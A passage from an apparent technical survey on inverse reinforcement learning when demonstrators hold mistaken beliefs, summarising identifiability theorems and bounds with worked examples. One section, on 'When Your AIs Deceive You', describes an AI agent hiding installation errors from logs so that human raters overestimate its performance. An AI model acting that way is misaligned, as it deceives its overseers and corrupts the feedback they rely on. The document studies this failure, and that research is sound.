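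For example, two people can each accept or decline a bet on a coin. Both think the coin is fair, but it lands heads 51% of the time. The first gains 1000 on heads and loses 1000 on tails, and for the second it is the other way round. Both also get 1 from the fun of playing, and declining is worth 0. Each expects the bet to be worth 1, so with λ = 1 each plays 73% of the time. In fact, the bet is worth 21 to the first and −19 to the second. Because they behave identically, the learner infers that both mildly prefer playing to declining, which is the right ranking for the first person and the wrong one for the second. If the coin were closer to fair, larger stakes would have the same effect.

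The figure of 0.5 comes from the same kind of pair. Skalse and Abate show that, if B and T differ, there are two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under B but are almost 1 apart under T. The learner has to give the same answer for both, so its answer must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that learnt rewards are usually this wrong. But whatever policy the learner sees, some rewards that could have produced that policy are very different from the one the learner returns. If the true reward can be anything, a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as taking the simplest, still does not guarantee that the learnt reward is close to the true one.

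In their appendix, Skalse and Abate consider the case where both the true reward and the learner's candidates come from a restricted class. If rewards depend only on the state and action, as in the equations here, reward can't be shifted between next states, and the two theorems may no longer apply. They add that the learner may still fail, as it can in the bet. If the gains and losses belong to the states of having won and having lost, instead of to the coin's landing, the rewards depend only on the state and action, but the two people still behave identically while their real interests are opposed.

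Shaping causes this. Shaping a reward with h under B does not change the demonstrator's behaviour, but it leaves a remainder of γ Σ (B − T) h under T. The learner cannot detect this remainder, which grows with h. Limiting what the reward can depend on is therefore not enough by itself. A limit on the size of the rewards would rule out bets with enormous stakes.

The appendix also gives a more positive result for learners with good background knowledge. Suppose 95% of true rewards are in some class, such as simple rewards, and the learner chooses from that class whenever a member fits. If the learner's model is robust within the class, the learnt reward will be close to the true one at least 95% of the time. Identifying such a class requires evidence about what people want that does not come from the behaviour itself.

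STARC distance is also a very strict standard. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly wrong, as it always is when the learner estimates it from a finite sample, because a very weak preference and its opposite produce almost the same behaviour. Even a learner with exactly the right dynamics lacks this guarantee. Its failure comes from demonstrators who are close to indifferent, whereas in the bet the true stakes are large.

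### A bound on lost performance

A second line of work measures how much reward the learner's policy loses, and its results are more reassuring. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study an expert and a learner who act in different environments, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in a car with different technical characteristics. The expert acts optimally under its own dynamics. The learner does not know that the expert's dynamics differ from its own, and it looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. The reward depends only on the state.

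They compare this learner with one whose expert acted under the learner's own dynamics. The difference in total true reward is at most

γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d

where |R|max is the largest absolute value of the reward. To calculate d, take the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities for each state and action, add them up, and use the largest total. Misplacing one percentage point of probability, for instance, makes d equal to 0.02. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight. It applies only if some policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's visits, which is not always possible.

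The squared factor arises because small differences in the dynamics build up. The matching policy gets the same total reward in the learner's environment as the expert got in its own, so the loss is the difference between the best totals achievable in the two environments. Under the same policy, the state probabilities in the two environments can differ by d after one step, 2d after two steps, and so on. The discounted sum of these differences is γ/(1 − γ)² times d.

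The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as future rewards count for more. Two policies can differ in total reward by at most 2|R|max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if d is below 2(1 − γ)/γ. This allows about 11 percentage points of misplaced probability when γ = 0.9, but only about one when γ = 0.99.

Viano and colleagues also propose a more cautious method, which trains the learner's policy against the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. This can protect performance without an estimate of the expert's dynamics.

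Their expert plans correctly for an environment that really does differ from the learner's, whereas the commuter has false beliefs about an environment she shares with the learner. The belief-error term still gives a similar bound in her case. For any two actions, the terms differ by at most γdR/(1 − γ), where R is again the range of her rewards and d now measures the gap between B and T. These differences add up over time, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). So a machine that fully optimises the inferred reward in the true environment loses at most γRd/(1 − γ)² compared with the policy that is best for her.

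### Why the two results are compatible

The performance bound shrinks to zero as the mistake shrinks, while Theorem 73 gives no guarantee however small the mistake is. Both results are correct because the bound measures loss in units of the true reward, whereas STARC distance does not depend on those units and compares only how two rewards rank policies.

When two options are nearly tied, a small mistake can produce the maximum STARC distance even though it barely affects the person. Suppose a person at the junction values the left road itself 1.59 more than the right, and the café is worth 4 to her. At the true chances of reaching the café, the right road is better by only 0.01. If she overestimates the chance of reaching it by the left road by one percentage point, the left road seems better by 0.03, and she takes it 50.7% of the time. The learner concludes that she prefers the left road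 overall. This reverses her true ranking, so the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. But always taking the left road would be only 0.01 worse for her than always taking the right, and if she learnt the true chances, her share of left turns would fall by one percentage point.

The bet has the same one-point mistake but larger stakes. An assistant that always plays for the second person costs her 19 each time. If both people learnt the true odds, the first would almost always play and the second almost never, but the learner would still predict that each plays 73% of the time. The performance bound allows for this because it grows with the size of the rewards. However, the learner cannot calculate the bound from behaviour alone, because it cannot infer the size of the stakes from a policy.

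## Proofs about demonstrations in several environments

Even if a demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, a reward inferred from her behaviour in one environment may not work in another. Skalse and Abate prove this for any change in the dynamics, however small. Their Theorem 52 shows that rewards that fit her behaviour in the old environment can have different optimal policies from one another in the new one. Theorem 53 shows that, whatever policy she follows, some pairs of rewards that both fit it have a STARC distance at or arbitrarily close to the maximum in the new environment, so they rank policies there in nearly opposite ways.

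Their example is a slippery grid. A step to the right takes the walker directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for either diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On average, both give 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down, so they lead to the same behaviour. If every step instead goes where the walker aims, she goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

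These rewards depend on where she lands, like the payoffs of the coin bet. If rewards depend only on the state and action, potential shaping causes a similar problem.

Theorems 54 and 55 give the same results for a change in the discount factor, as long as the demonstrator's actions affect where she goes. For example, adding 90 to the reward for entering a state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it makes no difference to someone with γ = 0.9, but it makes the visit worth 10 more to someone with γ = 0.8.

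All four theorems are about a learner that observes the demonstrator only in the old environment. A learner that also observes her in the new one can use her behaviour there to choose between the rewards.

### Environments built by the learner

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can build its own environments. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. They treat the scale of the rewards and any added constant as a choice of units. The remaining ambiguity arises because, in a given environment, the agent may never face a choice that reveals its rewards. For example, an agent that walks past y on the shortest path to x may or may not care about y. If the learner puts up walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent then goes to y,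 it must value y too.

If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a few environments are enough. It first pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which state it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state the same way.

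In every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds after each answer, it finds the odds at which the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at a 70% chance of the best state, the current state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

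Real experimenters have less freedom to choose environments. For a learner that must choose from a fixed set, Amin and Singh prove that picking the most informative environment at each step requires only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. In their simulations, the learner saw mazes with 100 squares and rewards of up to 10. When it used a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

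### When two environments are enough

At the junction, two environments are enough if the driver knows the roads. Suppose she has no preference between them and values the café at 4. With chances of 0.5 by the left road and 0.9 by the right, she turns left 17% of the time. If the roads swap quality, she turns left 83% of the time. In log odds, these shares are −1.6 and 1.6, so

liking for the left road − 0.4 × worth of the café = −1.6

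liking for the left road + 0.4 × worth of the café = 1.6

The only solution is a liking of 0 and a café worth 4.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for soft-optimal demonstrators. If the same reward applies in both environments, it must satisfy their formula in each. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the reward and leaves, for every state and action,

λ log( π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s) ) = γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

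The learner can observe the left side, and the unknowns are the value functions v₁ and v₂. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. The equations can't determine a constant added to the reward, so they fix at most 19 of the 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if such a constant is all that remains undetermined. In that case, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. The environments can also differ only in their discount factors, as when two people want the same things but one is more patient.

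Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a necessary and sufficient condition that a computer can check. The equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of them are independent. The condition held in all 100 of their tests on randomly generated environments. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, where moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

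Demonstrations cannot fully determine the reward, however many environments they cover, if part of the state changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and everything else, as the weather does. A bonus for every rainy day would not change the demonstrator's choices in any environment, because she cannot make it rain, so her choices cannot reveal the bonus. In a standard model of company investment, productivity shocks are independent in the same way. With 400 states, the equations had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward exactly after assuming it was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment.

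A learner can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the experts' behaviour in the observed environments gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. On a windy grid, demonstrations from four experts who faced different winds were enough to predict behaviour under other wind patterns, although the reward stayed ambiguous.

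Two nearly identical environments are of little use in practice because they magnify sampling error. If the difference in quality between the roads changes by only 0.01 from one environment to the other, the learner has to divide the change in log odds by 0.01 to estimate the café's worth, so an error of 0.05 in the log odds becomes an error of 5 in the estimate.

These results also hold only if the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments. If rewards depend on where the demonstrator lands, as on the slippery grid, the average reward for an action changes with the dynamics. A world with 10 states and 4 actions then has 400 rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Ten of these degrees of freedom are harmless, because shaping that depends on the actual next state cancels under any dynamics. Identifying the other 390 would take at least 13 environments,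 because each provides only 30 numbers.

### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations can be hard to collect, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses environments one at a time from a fixed list and requests a demonstration in each. The expert is soft-optimal with a known λ, and her reward is a weighted sum of known features. Her behaviour in a given environment depends on some combinations of weights but not on others, such as those that amount to shaping. The learner first goes through the list in order as a warm-up, then picks the environment where her behaviour would reveal most about the weights it has estimated poorly so far.

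Villin and colleagues measure the value lost when a machine uses the learnt reward in the least favourable environment on the list. They prove that, after the warm-up, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. In an environment outside the list, behaviour may depend on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals. This can leave an extra error that more demonstrations from the list cannot remove.

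Their largest saving came from a set of 100 random mazes, where a version of the method without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. In another test, the learner had 100 demonstrations from ten environments, some much more alike than others. Across 1,000 new environments, the worst loss was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one.

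### When the demonstrator does not know the dynamics

All these positive results assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of every environment she acts in. Amin and Singh's agent behaves optimally in whatever environment the learner builds, and Villin and colleagues' expert is soft-optimal in each environment the learner selects. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time, provided that "the expert adapts to these changes".

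That condition is hard to meet. In the investment model, the two environments differ only in how volatile productivity is, and the managers have to know which level of volatility they face. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab that varies the mass or friction of objects while a skilled operator demonstrates a task. The operator cannot tell that an object has become heavier until she handles it.

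Mistaken beliefs about the environment can mislead each of these methods. Suppose an agent in Amin and Singh's gambles always overestimates the chance of the best state by 0.1. It accepts gambles that are slightly too poor, so the learner sets the reward of every intermediate state 0.1 too low. In the mazes, the active learner often chose layouts in which walls blocked every goal. It did so because an expert who knows about the walls wanders at random, which shows that she values all the reachable squares equally. An expert who did not know about the walls would head for the goals, and the learner would infer that she likes the squares along the way.

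Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error proportional to the value the expert loses. For the person at the junction who misjudges the roads, this loss is about 0.96 (including the entropy bonus), or about a quarter of the café's value to her. As with the earlier performance bound, the learner cannot calculate this loss from behaviour alone.

If the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, two environments give 60 numbers from which to infer 40 rewards. If her beliefs can be different and wrong in each environment, each new environment gives 30 more numbers but adds 360 unknowns. Two environments then give 60 numbers for 760 unknowns, and ten give 300 for 3,640.

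The earlier argument about state-only rewards also extends to several environments, and shows that solutions always exist. Take any finite number of environments, any policy with positive probabilities in each, and any table f(s, a) of likings for actions. As before, let γ be above zero and choose a v that is very high in one state and very low in another, now the same in every environment. In environment e, let the demonstrator believe that each action leads to one of these two states, with odds that make the discounted average of v equal to

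λ log πₑ(a | s) − f(s, a) + k(s)

where k(s) is a number that does not depend on the action or the environment. Cao and colleagues' formula, with these beliefs in place of T, then gives the same reward in every environment:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) + v(s) − k(s)

So if her beliefs are unrestricted, her behaviour in any number of environments is compatible with any likings and dislikes for actions.

### The swapped roads

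A learner that assumes accurate beliefs avoids this ambiguity, but it can settle on the wrong answer. Consider again the person who has no preference between the roads and values the café at 4, but misjudges the chances and turns left 80% of the time. The roads now swap quality, but she does not notice and carries on as before. The learner knows the true chances before and after the swap, so it solves

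liking for the left road − 0.4 × worth of the café = 1.39

liking for the left road + 0.4 × worth of the café = 1.39

The only solution is that she values the café at 0 and turning left at 1.39. Before the swap, the learner's possible answers included the café's true value of 4, paired with an invented liking of 2.99 for the left road. The extra data rule out that true value.

An assistant with this reward would have no reason to drive her straight to the café. It would also expect her to keep turning left 80% of the time if the café closed, when she would turn left only half the time. After the swap, even telling her the true chances would reveal little. The left road really is better by 0.4 now, so her share of left turns would rise only from 80% to 83%. Telling her before the swap would have cut that share to 17%.

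More environments do not help as long as she fails to notice the changes. Whatever the true difference between the roads, the learner sees her turn left 80% of the time, which is what a worthless café and a liking of 1.39 predict.

The same thing happens in longer problems. If the demonstrator follows one policy π in every environment, the log-policy reward fits all of them, because it fits under any dynamics. If any two of the environments are value-distinguishing, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that no other reward fits, apart from an added constant. In a single environment, relabelling the policy as a reward would be only one of many possible answers. The result also applies to a demonstrator who knows the environments differ but acts out of habit.

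### Assumptions that make the reward recoverable

The learner's errors depend on how the demonstrator's beliefs respond to changes in the environment. Every demonstrator in this table values the café at 4 and has no preference between the roads. The last two columns show what a learner infers if it assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate.

| Her beliefs about the roads | Left turns before the swap | Left turns after the swap | Inferred liking for left road | Inferred worth of café |
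|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 17% | 83% | 0 | 4 |
| Always too favourable to the left road by 0.2 | 31% | 92% | 0.80 | 4 |
| Half the true difference | 31% | 69% | 0 | 2 |
| Unchanged by the swap | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| One swap behind | 83% | 17% | 0 | −4 |

In every row, the inferred reward fits both shares exactly. The last row describes someone who always acts on how the roads were before the latest swap. The learner infers that she wants to avoid the café exactly as much as she really wants to reach it.

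Several kinds of further knowledge would help. The conclusions below are derivations from Cao and colleagues' formula, which they state only for known dynamics.

If the demonstrator's beliefs are known to be accurate in two value-distinguishing environments, the learner can infer the reward from her behaviour in those two alone. For a commuter, these might be her home town before and after a well-publicised bridge closure. Her beliefs about other environments can be wrong without affecting the result, as long as the learner does not use her behaviour there to infer the reward.

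The learner can also handle a demonstrator whose beliefs are wrong everywhere, if it knows how those beliefs change with the environment. It then replaces T₁ and T₂ in the equations with her beliefs, B₁ and B₂. For the person who is one swap behind, this gives the correct answer of 4. The rank condition must now hold for the environments as she believes them to be. If she does not notice the swap, B₁ and B₂ are the same, so the second environment adds no information, even for a learner that knows her beliefs exactly.

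Suppose instead that the learner knows only that she makes the same error in every environment, not how large it is. In the 10-state world, 14 environments would then supply more numbers than there are unknowns, as with the 14 steps before a deadline, but this does not prove that the solution is unique.

At the junction, no number of changes to the roads lets the learner distinguish the person's error from a liking for the left road. In the second row, her error of 0.2 always adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 to the value of turning left, so she behaves exactly like someone with accurate beliefs who likes the left road by 0.80. The learner gets the café's worth right, but to distinguish the error from a liking, it needs to see her behavior when the café's worth changes. If the café closes and she knows it, the error stops mattering and she turns left half the time, which shows that she has no preference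 between the roads. In longer problems, changing the roads can also change the value of places further on, which may help to distinguish an error from a liking.

The form of the error also matters. If someone believes every difference is half its actual size, the learner can correctly infer how much she likes the left road, but not the café's worth. Because the learner doesn't know the fraction, it can infer only the café's worth multiplied by that fraction.

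The learner can also ask for evidence that does not depend on the demonstrator's forecasts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, including choices between two complete trajectories. In the paper's model, such a choice depends only on the rewards along the two trajectories, so beliefs about where actions lead do not affect it. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when there were only five queries, but comparisons narrowed them most when data was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity, so the learner would still need several environments. The person making the comparisons would not have to know the dynamics of those environments.

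### When behaviour can refute accurate beliefs

Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no reward may fit both environments, in which case at least one of the learner's assumptions is false. The exact condition under which no reward fits is again a derivation, this time from the belief-error term.

In environment e, a learner that assumes accurate beliefs infers the real reward plus the belief-error term plus shaping. It can use one reward everywhere only if it can choose functions hₑ of the state so that

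γ Σ ( Bₑ(s′ | s, a) − Tₑ(s′ | s, a) ) Vₑ(s′) + γ Σ Tₑ(s′ | s, a) hₑ(s′) − hₑ(s)

is the same in every environment, for each state and action. If no choice of hₑ achieves this, her behaviour refutes the learner's assumptions. If some choice does, no amount of data from these environments can refute them.

In the 10-state world, two value-distinguishing environments supply 60 numbers. The reward can account for only 39 of them, because adding a constant to it has no effect. The policies must therefore satisfy 21 further conditions, and each new environment adds another 30. Errors that vary haphazardly between environments will almost always violate some of these conditions, but the error of someone who notices no changes satisfies all of them, however many environments there are.

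At the junction, the condition is that her believed difference is a straight-line function of the true difference. Any two points lie on a line, so a single swap can never show that her beliefs are inaccurate. The learner needs at least three different road conditions to test them. Even then, three of the mistaken people in the table would pass: the one with a constant error, the one who believes every difference is half its true size, and the one who never notices.

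The person who is one swap behind would fail it. Suppose the left road has been better by 0.4 and the roads then become equally good. She still acts as if the left road were better and turns left 83% of the time. The learner, which has inferred that she dislikes the café and does not care about the roads, predicts 50%.

A change in behaviour while the dynamics stay the same would also be evidence against accurate beliefs, as when the person at the junction changes how often she turns left after hearing the true chances. But this test is weak after the swap, because learning the true chances from her trips would barely change how often she turns left.

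With limited data, the learner must judge whether a poor fit reflects more than sampling error. Even a clearly poor fit does not show that the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs caused it, because what she wants may have changed between environments, or she may not choose in the soft-optimal way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing her in more environments cannot settle how rational she is.

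## Proofs about what can be recovered when beliefs or rewards are known

If the learner knows the reward, it can infer much more about beliefs from behaviour. Suppose it knows that the person at the junction values the café at 4 and has no preference between the roads themselves. She turns left 80% of the time, so she must think the left road's chance of reaching the café is 0.35 higher. Her choices reveal only this difference, so chances of 0.85 and 0.50 fit as well as 0.40 and 0.05.

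To find each chance separately, the learner can replace the right road with a shuttle that reaches the café with a stated probability. She will take the left road and the shuttle equally often when that probability equals her own estimate for the left road. This works only if she believes the stated probability and doesn't mind the shuttle.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses such points of indifference to recover an entire causal model, meaning a graph showing which variables affect which and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The version below adds made-up numbers.

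A doctor treats a disease with two types that she cannot tell apart. Treatment A cures only type 1 and treatment B only type 2. Her reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and the observer knows this. An older drug may affect which type a patient develops.

The observer first makes sure that no patient takes the older drug. The doctor chooses A, so she must think type 1 is more likely. The observer then gives type 2 to a randomly chosen share m of the patients and tells her the share, but not which patients. If she thinks each of the others has type 2 with probability p, A is worth (1 − m)(1 − p) to her and B is worth (1 − m)p + m. As m rises, she switches to B when the two are equal, which gives

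p = 1 − 1 / ( 2(1 − m) )

If she switches at m = 37.5%, p is 20%. The observer repeats the experiment with every patient on the older drug. She now switches at 16.7%, so p is 40%, and she must believe that the drug doubles the risk of type 2. Finally, the observer leaves drug use alone, and she switches at 28.6%, so p is 30%. This is halfway between 20% and 40%, so she thinks half the patients take the drug. The observer has inferred her beliefs about disease type and drug use, neither of which she observes, from her choices between two treatments.

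Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that directly affect the reward and working back through their causes. Their Theorem 1 shows that if an agent chooses optimally under all such changes, its policies identify the causal model of every variable that affects the reward. This holds for almost all decision problems. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable change the spread of the reward but never its average.

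Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. An agent's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, she may switch anywhere between 34% and 41% in the first experiment, and the inferred p could be anything from 16% to 24%. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links can go undetected.

The theorems assume that the agent does well when any variable in the environment changes, including variables it cannot see, and when the observer hides some of its usual information. The changes include fixing a variable, altering its value by a set rule, and any random mixture of these. The theorems also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This last condition excludes most sequential problems,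 although Richens and Everitt expect that they can relax it. Levine describes a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and Abel on agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. Such an agent's policy reveals the environment's transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for goals made of n sub-goals.

The observer must know the reward function and the list of variables, and must see the agent's exact policy under every change. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each showed only one sampled action.

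Assuming low regret under every change is close to assuming accurate beliefs, because an agent with a badly wrong model would do badly under some of the changes. That is why the theorems recover the true causal model. The calculation for the doctor, however, recovers her own estimate of 20% even if that estimate is wrong, as long as she acts on consistent estimates and believes the shares she hears.

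It requires the observer to be right about her reward. Suppose she subtracts 0.1 from her reward for the side effects of treatment B. The same switches then imply estimates of 28% without the older drug and 46% with it, instead of 20% and 40%. The observer could measure this penalty by assigning every patient a type at stated odds, so that her estimates no longer matter. She would switch to B when the chance of type 2 reached 55%, instead of the 50% expected without the penalty. Like Amin and Singh's gambles, this works only if she believes the odds.

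Outside such experiments, the observer needs situations where the goal is obvious, such as a tennis match, where the player wants to win. Reddy and colleagues first learn people's believed dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then infer their rewards in other tasks.

### Beliefs about changes that nobody has seen

Observers usually can't run all these experiments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer who has watched an agent in only one environment can predict about its behaviour if the environment changes. They assume that the observer sees the reward and the results of every decision, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the original environment.

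In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All of these patients are healthy after treatment 1, and half are healthy after treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1.

The 40% who were already at level 1 should respond as before, which favours treatment 1 by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at level 1. The AI might believe that only treatment 1 would work for them, or that only treatment 0 would. It could therefore believe that the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the observations exactly but lead to opposite choices. In one, treatment 1 keeps 80% of patients healthy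 and treatment 0 keeps 20% healthy. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the known difference is larger than the unknown part. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the known difference would have been 0.45 and the unknown part at most 0.1, so the AI would have to prefer treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also derive results under weaker assumptions. The table gives the range for the advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it.

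| What the observer assumes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug sets blood pressure to level 1 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Something unknown changes blood pressure, and 90% of patients are now at level 1 | −0.55 | 1 |
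| Something unknown changes blood pressure, with no further data | −1 | 1 |

The last row allows every possible value, so the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice. Theorem 3 proves this for any past behaviour. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the measured reward, the range is also −1 to 1.

The agent in these examples is right about everything the observer has seen. Even a known reward and accurate beliefs about the old environment are therefore not enough to predict behaviour in a new one. The commuter, for instance, might know exactly how often traffic blocks the bridge and still be wrong about whether a second lane would clear it. Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range of models it could have. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers the extreme case, where the observer sees enough changes to the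 environment to leave only one possible model.

### When the learner knows the beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume the person's beliefs are known and ask what the learner can infer about the reward. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of trajectories and the learner infers a reward from their choices. Often the person sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the person reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation.

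The *belief matrix* M describes how the person fills in what she cannot see. It has a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each possible trajectory. Each entry is the probability she gives to that trajectory after those observations. Let G list the *return* of each trajectory, which is its discounted sum of rewards. Then MG lists the return she expects after each sequence of observations, and she prefers o to o′ with probability

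1 / ( 1 + exp( −β ( (MG)(o) − (MG)(o′) ) ) )

where β sets how sharply she chooses.

A learner that wrongly assumes the person giving feedback sees everything learns which trajectories look good to her. If she isn't suspicious enough about missing error messages, hiding errors looks like the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that when such a learner's policy is not truly optimal, and the best policy doesn't look optimal to her, the learner's policy makes her overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, gives up real return to stop her underestimating its performance, or does both.

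A learner that knows M can do better. With unlimited comparisons it can work out MG up to a constant, but it still has to get from MG to G. It cannot detect a change to the returns that averages to zero in every row of M. Such a change matters only if some reward for individual states could produce it. Theorem 5.2 shows that the comparisons identify the return up to a constant exactly when no nonzero change meets both conditions:

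ker M ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here ker M is the set of changes that average to zero under every row of M, and im Γ is the set of returns that a state reward can produce.

The condition fails in the example with hidden errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the person who sees this log thinks suppression is as likely as not. If successful installations have a return of 6 without suppression and 4 with it, she expects a return of 5. She would also expect 5 if the returns were −90 and 100. A machine that optimised the second pair of returns would suppress messages at every opportunity, even though the learner knew her beliefs exactly.

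In other cases, the structure of the reward removes the ambiguity. Suppose someone compares two-day trips and knows how many days were sunny, but not in which order. If she thinks both orders are equally likely, her comparisons would stay the same if the return of sun followed by rain rose by 1 and the return of rain followed by sun fell by 1. But without discounting, no reward for sunny and rainy days could produce that change, because both trips have one of each and so must have the same return. Lang and colleagues find that the ambiguity disappears for a similar reason in a second software example, where a missing message can mean either success or a skipped installation.

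Lang and colleagues also ran four small tests with a simulated person. A learner that used the belief matrix found the best policy in three of them, while the standard method failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return (Theorem 5.4). This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a tiny mistake about beliefs can make the inferred reward very wrong, because their proof uses pairs of rewards that lead to identical behaviour, as in the coin bet, and Theorem 5.4 assumes that no such pairs exist. The theorem's bound on the error grows with the size of the returns and becomes very loose when two different returns lead to almost the same comparisons.

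The main difficulty is obtaining the matrix. Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs differ between people, and that nobody forms beliefs about the whole state of a complex system. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. Another option is to show people the full trajectory in some cases, despite the cost, so that the learner has fewer of their guesses to model.

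### When the learner has to estimate the beliefs

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the learner has to calculate the beliefs itself. It receives noisy observations of a hidden state and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule at every step, using a learnt model of the dynamics and observations. Errors in the model affect every update, so they could build up over time.

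Theorem 4.1 limits this. With the letters changed, the expected belief error at step t is at most

(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × L × ( e_obs + ½ (3 − 2k_obs) e_dyn )

where α = (1 − k_dyn)(4 − 3k_obs) must be below 1. The belief error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the learnt and true models give to any set of states. The terms e_dyn and e_obs measure the errors in the learnt parameters for the dynamics and the observations, and L limits the size of the features in the model. The number k_dyn is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and k_obs is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities of any two states. An overlap of 1 means that the probabilities are identical.

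If k_dyn is 0.8 and k_obs is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the total error is at most twice the error that one step adds. If both are 0.5, α is 1.25 and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem needs the influence of past states to fade quickly. In the commuter's town it does not, because turning left on one street leads somewhere completely different from turning left on another, so k_dyn is zero.

Zolnouri and Cayci then split the error in the inferred reward into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people make more of them. The second comes from the learner's wrong model, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third comes from an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features.

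The person in their model compares trajectories as if she had used the true dynamics, so only the learner makes mistakes. But Theorem 4.1 applies to any two nearby models in its class, one of which is true, so it would also limit how far a person's beliefs about the hidden state could drift if her own model were slightly wrong.

### Recovering a mistaken belief and the utility together

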